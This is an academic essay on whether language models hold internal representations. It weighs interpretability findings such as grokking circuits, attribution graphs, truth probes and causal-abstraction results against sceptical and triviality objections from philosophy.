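In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a network that switched from memorising to calculating. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

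The trained network places each number on a circle and combines their angles. On one of its circles, each step from a number to the next is 360 × 14 / 113, or about 44.602 degrees. Suppose the network has to add 100 and 50. Leaving out complete turns, 100 is at α = 140.18 degrees and 50 is at β = 70.09 degrees. The network has the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two standard identities:

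cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.27 degrees, the angle of 37 on the circle. The right answer is 37, since 100 + 50 − 113 = 37.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its position and 210.27 degrees. The score is 1 for 37 and 0.712 for 38. But 45 gets 0.998, because eight steps of 44.602 degrees almost make a complete turn. The network separates 37 from 45 more clearly by adding up the scores from five circles with different step sizes. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

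Nanda and colleagues found that a formula of this kind accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. They also found that the circular method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised pairs. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised part.

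*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar periodic features in a model that gives its answer as an image. But grokking doesn't always lead to the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

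The sceptic can't claim that this network is a look-up table, but can still deny that it has representations. Its input tokens are arbitrary labels, and one can describe everything it does as rotation without saying that an angle stands for a number. This makes the network a good example for a sceptic who hoped to replace representations with better mathematics.

### Good predictions from a poor map

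A model can also predict well without an orderly internal structure. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers was incoherent and included streets that don't exist.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the tests in this study draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which concerns when a system needs to distinguish between two histories. If two routes end at the same corner, facing the same way, a model with a coherent map should allow exactly the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different corners, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. A model can predict the next turn very well and still fail these tests, because many corners allow the same next turn.

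This result favours the sceptic because it shows that a model can predict well without an accurate internal map. The models may still have represented something, though. Someone with a badly distorted idea of a city can still represent some of its streets, and the tests compared the models' outputs, not their activations. Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello and logic puzzles, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that coherence varied between models.

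Yetman gives an example of a shortcut in language. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early Google model, could detect when one sentence follows from another. It tended to output yes when the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor paid the actor". The shortcut worked on common test sets but failed on sentences the researchers chose to expose it.

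In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz try to accommodate both orderly and disorderly results. They divide understanding into three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a single internal feature for many descriptions of the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features into facts and keeps track of changes.
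- **Principled understanding:** the model replaces a collection of separate facts with a procedure that covers them all.

Their example of the first tier is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. It named the bridge as the McDonald's food with the most calories. Othello-GPT's board fits the second tier, and modular addition fits the third.

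Beckmann and Queloz add that models can use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, which makes their understanding very different from ours. So finding either a good procedure or a shortcut in a model doesn't rule out the other.

A sceptic can reject the word "understanding" for all of this, but it is harder to deny that the bridge feature is a representation, because it responds specifically to the bridge and affects what the model writes about. But researchers found it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this method sometimes produces statistical artefacts or features that don't generalise.

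### Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers moved from studying single features to studying chains of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a stand-in for parts of the model out of features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the score of the next token. A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in that model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

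Goldstein and Levinstein report three of the findings, one of which is that the model combines separately stored facts. Anthropic gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which led to "Austin", whereas a table could store "Austin" as the continuation of this sentence or similar ones. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

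This experiment has the same form as swapping activations in the same-or-different network. Approximate matching does not easily explain the result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, and the texts most like it would still call for "Austin". The sceptic has to accept that the model has an intermediate state that distinguishes one US state from another, and that a later step uses it. The sceptic can still say that this intermediate state tracks a cluster of words that occur with "Texas", rather than the place itself.

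Another finding limits that reply. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while language-specific parts of the model handle the final translation. Anthropic's researchers asked the model in each language for the opposite of "small". They found shared features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, and replacing "small" with "hot" inside the model produced the word for "cold" in all three languages. So the state can't be about just the English word "small". A sceptic could still say that it is about a pattern that runs through texts in several languages, though that pattern is hard to specify without mentioning what the words mean.

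The model also plans rhymes. Anthropic's researchers gave it a first line that ended in "grab it" and asked for a second that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

Rhyme planning shows that little follows from the claim that a model only predicts the next token. The model outputs one token at a time, but some of its activations affect that token by way of a planned word several tokens ahead. The content of a state may also be easier to identify here than in the other cases. The state isn't just a trace of the planned word, since that word hasn't appeared yet and may never appear if researchers intervene. The plan is about the word "rabbit", so we can identify its content without settling whether the model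 is in contact with rabbits. A sceptic who says the state merely causes the later word has to explain why, when an intervention changes the planned word, the words leading up to it also change to suit the new ending.

The method has serious limits. Parts of each graph describe the stand-in, which doesn't match the original model perfectly, and researchers choose the labels for the features. Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that the model uses messier processes for the rest. The findings also come from one small model, now several generations old. Larger successors may work similarly, but they could have both better procedures and more shortcuts.

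### States that mark sentences as true

To find beliefs, rather than states for things like Texas or a rhyme, researchers have looked for activations that distinguish sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false. In an early attempt, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on activations from LLaMA, a Meta model, using six sets of true and false sentences. Yetman reports that the probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the sentences, in some cases below chance.

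A probe that scores below chance is making systematic errors rather than guessing. Suppose a probe classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It may be responding to how familiar the pairing of Paris and France is. Negation reverses the truth of a sentence but hardly changes its words, so a probe that relies on familiarity will consistently misclassify negated sentences.

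Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the four requirements for belief-like states that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed. They trained linear probes both on the vectors that pass between layers and on the outputs of single attention heads, the separate attention computations within a layer. Their verdicts were:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
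| Accuracy | Strong sensitivity to truth in large models |
| Use | Shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changed later behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects |

The results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard theories of belief. One is minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief roughly by what it does.

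A realist about representation most needs the results on accuracy and use. If a state distinguishes true sentences from false ones and the model's behaviour depends on it, a sceptic can't call it an unused by-product, but can still ask whether it tracks truth or something that usually goes with truth, such as what most people believe.

The case for belief is weaker, because coherence was only moderate. People also have inconsistent beliefs, so a few contradictions wouldn't disqualify a model, but nobody has a principled way to say how many would. The uniformity result is also open to doubt. Training a probe on many subjects favours a direction that works for all of them, even if the model handles truth about cities and truth about numbers by partly separate means. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness or contact with the world can accept all four results and still deny that the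 models believe anything.

### Estimates along a curve

In statistics, "belief" can also mean a probability distribution over possibilities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a model encodes such a distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, long lists of whole numbers such as 533, 460, 689 and 432, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a particular mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve.

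Approximate matching doesn't easily explain this. There are 10³⁰⁰ possible lists of 100 numbers between 0 and 999, and two lists drawn from the same bell curve may differ at almost every position. To match them, a model would first need to detect something like their mean and spread.

Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 and recorded the activations. Plotted in a few dimensions, the activations formed a smooth curve, with neighbouring means next to each other. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Linear probes told the means apart with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. However, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked well only for means near those values, and no single direction stood for "larger mean" along the whole curve.

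This affects how researchers should edit activations. They usually average the activations for 300, average those for 700, and move in a straight line from one average to the other. Suppose the curve is a circle centred on (0, 0), with 300 at (1, 0) and 700 at (0, 1). The point halfway along the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre, while every point on the circle is 1 from it. If distance from the centre affects something else, the edit will change that too. In Llama, moving in a straight line until the mean of the predicted numbers was 500 also made them much more spread out. Moving along the curve changed the mean but kept the spread much closer to its original value.

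An edit with side effects therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a state for the property being edited, because the researchers may have moved the activations along the wrong path. The sceptic can reply that a researcher who is free to choose any curve could make almost any edit work. The curve in this study came from the activations for known means, which limits that freedom, though the researchers still chose which activations to record.

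In May 2026 another researcher repeated the study and found the same curves and the same advantage for editing along them. The researcher had less success with the paper's claim that a probe for an intermediate mean, such as 350, can be constructed from the probes on either side. The constructed probes resembled the trained ones much less closely than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even with the code they had released. A drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer also disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different procedure, so the original method at least partly caused it. Neither problem affects the editing results, which matter more for whether the model uses these states.

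A sceptic who accepts the study must grant that the model keeps an estimate of the mean and spread, and that its predictions depend on that estimate. But "estimate" can be a purely mathematical term here, like the average on a spreadsheet. The activations could summarise the numbers so far without representing the process that produces them.

Sarfati and colleagues gave a model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, but its predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens. If the model's internal state is about the process producing the numbers, it was wrong about the spread during that time, but it may not have been wrong about anything if it only summarizes the list, which did contain two widely separated groups of numbers.

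## Whether a representation can be read into any network

The board in Othello-GPT and the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence of representations only if researchers could have failed to find them. A sceptic can accept every such finding and still object that, with a flexible enough translation, researchers could find any algorithm in any network. Philosophers raised this objection about computers in general in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2025 computer scientists proved a version of it for neural networks.

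### Rocks and walls

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between states A and B. A rock warming in the sun might be 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and then 20.4 degrees at one-minute intervals. If A means "20.1 or 20.3" and B means "20.2 or 20.4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. This works for any automaton, because the rock is never in the same state twice and we can label each state as we like. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

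These arguments apply to matrix multiplication as well as to representations. If a wall runs WordStar in the same sense as a computer does, it also multiplies matrices in the same sense as a chip does. A sceptic who relies on Putnam or Searle therefore can't treat "it's only matrix multiplication" as a plain fact about a language model.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejected Putnam's argument and set stricter conditions for carrying out a computation. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do, whereas an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened from other states. Chalmers also required the system to have a separate part for each component of the computation's state, with the parts affecting one another as those components do. There is no reason to expect a rock's parts to interact like the variables of a word processor.

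In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program. That may be true of a single run, but people explaining a language model want to know what it would have written if the input or an activation had been different.

A language model has separate parts that affect one another, and researchers can test what it would have done with different activations by copying them in from another run. Causal abstraction, which requires matching interventions to have matching effects, therefore seems to meet Chalmers's demands. But it needs a translation from the network's activations to the variables of the simpler model, and the definition doesn't limit how complicated that translation can be.

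### Any algorithm that gives the right answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They made five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as all texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
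- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and activations to fit the algorithm, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network always gets the task right.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for language models. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The last assumption limits the theorem's scope. The theorem implies that we can match a model that only completes sentences with every procedure that would complete them in the same way, but not that the model is also playing chess.

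The proof works by recoding the activations. The small network from the discussion of rotations can illustrate this. It outputs 1 only if its inputs p and q are both 1. To do this, it tests whether 1.28u + 0.60v, a weighted sum of its two hidden activations, equals 2. That sum is p + q. A different algorithm also always gives the right answer. It sets S to 1 if p and q are the same, then outputs 1 if both S and p are 1.

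To find S in the network, we give each run a code made of two numbers, either of which is enough to identify the input:

| Input (p, q) | Activations (u, v) | Code | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, −0.34) | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.28, 0.60) | (4, 4) | 1 | 1 |

We read S from the first number of the code, so 1 or 4 means "same" and 2 or 3 means "different". We then copy the first number from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0). The code becomes (1, 3), which no input produces. According to the algorithm, S is now 1 and p is still 1, so the output should be 1. We can choose which activations (1, 3) stands for so that the network gives this output. If we choose u = 1 and v = 1.2, the sum is 1.28 + 0.72 = 2, and the network outputs 1.

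We can assign activations in the same way to the eleven other codes that no input produces. Every transplant then has the effect the algorithm predicts, although the network still only adds p and q. The general proof repeats this layer by layer for an endless list of inputs. There are always enough activations to assign, because more activations lead to each output than there are codes to fill.

The comparison of p and q happens in our code book, not in the network. But if we looked only at the transplant results, we would conclude that the network has a state that carries information about sameness and that it uses this information.

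### Matching untrained networks

The theorem proves that a code book exists, not that anyone can find it. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard the search was, and say that even many-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the necessary interventions. However, Sutter and colleagues report such a failure for only one of the three algorithms they tried on their first task, and the other searches mostly succeeded.

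That task was the one with two pairs of objects. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network that can bend the space of activations. For the circuit that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, rotations matched much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the flexible map matched almost perfectly in every layer. The flexible map failed on an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step, scoring around 50 per cent. It could fit 1,000 examples of that algorithm but not 1.28 million, so it probably had too little capacity.

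The flexible map also scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task in training. Yet with the flexible map, untrained models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly.

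An untrained model can't do the task, but its activations still contain information about which names occurred and in what order. A powerful map can compute the answer itself from this information, then produce activations that make the model output the right name. The score therefore partly measures what the map has learned.

Sutter and colleagues found a difference between trained and untrained models when they changed the test. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the sentences used to fit the map. When they used different names for fitting and testing, they found no map that worked for the untrained model with 410 million weights. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well.

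### An unnatural mapping

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which we can see exactly what a contrived mapping adds. The original circuit for the two-pair task checks whether each pair is the same (B₁ and B₂) and then whether those results agree (C). The alternative circuit has these variables instead:

- D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step.
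- C copies D₂.

D₁ has no effect on anything. We can still translate this circuit into the original by reading B₁ from D₁ and setting B₂ to 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal.

Suppose the input is (1, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the answer is "match" and C is 1. Changing B₁ to 1 in the original circuit changes C to 0, but changing D₁ to 1 in the alternative circuit leaves C at 1. To get the right result, we also have to replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only A₃ and A₄. D₂ then becomes 0, and so does C.

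This intervention rebuilds part of the circuit instead of changing a value in it. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the alternative circuit implements the original in a minimal sense, since the translation gives complete control over the output. But they doubt that we should explain the alternative circuit's success by saying that it represents whether each pair is the same. Their doubt seems right if a representation needs a vehicle, because B₁'s supposed effect on C comes from the researcher and not from any state of the alternative circuit.

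### Allowing only simple maps

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, would exclude code books and prevent the false match in the network that adds p and q. If we copy one rotated coordinate from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0), the sum is at most about 1.21 at any angle, and the network needs 2.

Sutter and colleagues also tested maps on networks that they had trained to follow a known algorithm. Each input contained three pairs of objects, and the variables a, b and c record whether the objects in each pair are the same. One algorithm computes "(a and b) or (b and c)" and the other computes "b and (a or c)", which always gives the same answer. Rotations gave a perfect score to the algorithm each network was trained on. They gave the other algorithm about 75 per cent in the network trained on the first and about 65 per cent in the network trained on the second. The flexible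 map hardly distinguished the algorithms in either network. But the training had put each variable into its own group of activations, which makes the variables easy to find with a rotation. A network that learned in the usual way might be harder to read.

Some networks store information in ways that a linear map can't separate. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and encoded a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model encodes in a non-linear way, but researchers may still find one. Llama's estimates of the mean of a list of numbers already lie along a curve, and editing them along a straight line has side effects.

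Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features, which together imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, the gender of the subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with linear maps more flexible than a rotation, but rotations failed on tasks that required more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is. That is a problem for realists, who need each content to have a vehicle.

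Linearity therefore seems to be a useful precaution rather than part of what makes something a representation. Allowing only states that the system itself uses is a restriction closer to the realist's idea. In the hand-built network for the two-pair task, copying (0, 0) into the first two activations gave (0, 0, 1, 0), which the network also produces on its own from the input (1, 1, 1, 0). But the activations u = 1 and v = 1.2 never occur in the network that adds p and q.

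Rejecting every intervention that creates unfamiliar activations would be too strict, because some of the best evidence from Othello-GPT comes from edits corresponding to boards that no legal game can produce. Those edits followed one procedure for many games and squares, whereas a code book needs a separate entry for every combination. Millhouse's idea that a good interpretation is one that a short program can compute would therefore favour the Othello edits.

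It is hard to know which states a system uses, since researchers were supposed to learn this from the interventions. They need some evidence that doesn't come from the interventions they used to fit the map.

### Controls for probes and features

Researchers who use probes faced a similar problem. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns arbitrary labels as well as it learns real grammatical categories, its success on the categories may come from memorising words. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers measured how complex a probe had to be, but that the field never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

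Untrained networks are another control, particularly useful for sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models and to versions with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Scores were often similar for trained and untrained models, especially at larger sizes. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

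This is likely because random layers preserve much of the text's structure. A feature that is active only at the word "rabbit" is easy to describe, and an untrained network can have one because that word always starts as the same vector. Heap and colleagues found that features in untrained models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and untrained networks in models of chess games and in language models with one layer.

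So a clear description of a feature isn't by itself evidence that the model learned it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is better supported, because amplifying it changes what the model writes about.

The features can also depend on the random values from which the search starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the same search more than once and changed only those values. In one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of 131,000 features were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations and not a complete list of what the model uses. This supports Cao's pragmatism about vehicles, though a realist can still defend individual features that recur across runs and have the right effects.

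### Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs

A description that captures how a model works should remain useful when the inputs change. If a child compares two pairs of faces by checking whether the faces in each pair are the same, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues think a state that fails such a test represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Llama 3 8B. For each of five tasks, they took an algorithm that earlier research had proposed and used rotations to locate its variables in the model. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in questions about whether an item costs between two amounts lowered the model's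 accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether they could use the variables to predict which answers would be wrong. In their most successful method, they copied a variable's value from the run on the new input into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted, the model had probably computed the variable properly, so they predicted that its answer to the new input was right.

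They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows only the best of four versions of the confidence method.

| Task and change | Copying the variable | Confidence | Probe |
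|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who received the object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction, length increased | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Copying the variable gave the best results in eight of ten tests. The probe scored higher than copying on familiar price questions, 0.955 to 0.907, but not once the inputs changed. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with correct answers to the original questions but that the model didn't use to reach them.

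This evidence counts against the claim that researchers merely read the variables into the model. They located each variable without using the changed inputs, and it still carried information about when the model would fail. The evidence is stronger for the first two tasks, where researchers know the algorithm well, than for the exam, where they know little beyond the multiple-choice format. Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers that strongly affected the output but predicted success poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. So a state can strongly affect the output without being useful for predicting new cases.

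### Mistakes and simpler descriptions

New inputs also help with the problem of how a network can be mistaken. A circuit with every exception built in fits a network better than the simple circuit does, but under that description the network is never wrong. To say that the network misrepresents something, we therefore have to prefer the less accurate description.

Dennett's Jones likewise gave up some accuracy for a shorter description when he bet on the simple pattern. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces and gives the wrong answer for 10 pairs out of 1,000. Adding a list of those 10 exceptions to the simple description takes about 78 bits and makes it one percentage point more accurate. The list doesn't help with the next 1,000 pairs because it includes none of them, so the simple description predicts those pairs just as well and is shorter.

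This argument works best when the errors have no pattern. Suppose a language model uses a plural verb whenever a plural noun comes just before it, as in "The key to the cabinets are". The description "it tracks the number of the nearest noun" would then predict new sentences better than "it tracks the number of the subject but makes mistakes". By this standard, the model correctly represents the number of the nearest noun and doesn't misrepresent the number of the subject. In intermediate cases, a slightly longer description makes slightly fewer errors, and Dennett thought the choice between descriptions could then be up to us.

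Further training might settle some of these cases. If it removes the exceptions and leaves the simple rule, we have a reason to treat the exceptions as failures to follow that rule. The network that learned to add modulo 113 lost its memorised answers in this way.

### What would answer the sceptic

Prediction on new inputs is the restriction that best answers the sceptic. It applies to mappings of any form, so researchers don't have to assume that models encode everything linearly. It also gives a reason to prefer states that the model uses, since a contrived mapping is unlikely to keep working when the inputs change.

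The theorem still guarantees that a perfect code book exists for every possible input. But Sutter and colleagues point out that constructing it would require perfect information about the network and its activations, and that nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. Such a code book would also be no shorter than a list of the cases, so it wouldn't reveal a real pattern in Dennett's sense. A short map is much harder to dismiss if researchers fit it to some inputs and it then works for very different ones.

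How much a test on new inputs shows depends on how they differ from the inputs used in the search. In the experiment with Pythia, the untrained model still passed on new sentences but failed on new names. For the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could choose the features using only questions about state capitals, then keep them fixed. If these features represent Texas, replacing them with California features should also change the model's answers about the state's largest city, its neighbours and its governor, in wordings and languages not used in the search. The same search on an untrained copy should find nothing that works on these questions, and rival descriptions of the features, such as a set of words that often occur near "Dallas", should predict the answers less well.

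If the features failed these tests, the sceptic would be right that the label "Texas" reflected the search more than the model. If they passed, the sceptic could still argue that the features track how people write about Texas rather than the place itself, but that objection would be about what the features represent and would accept that they represent something.
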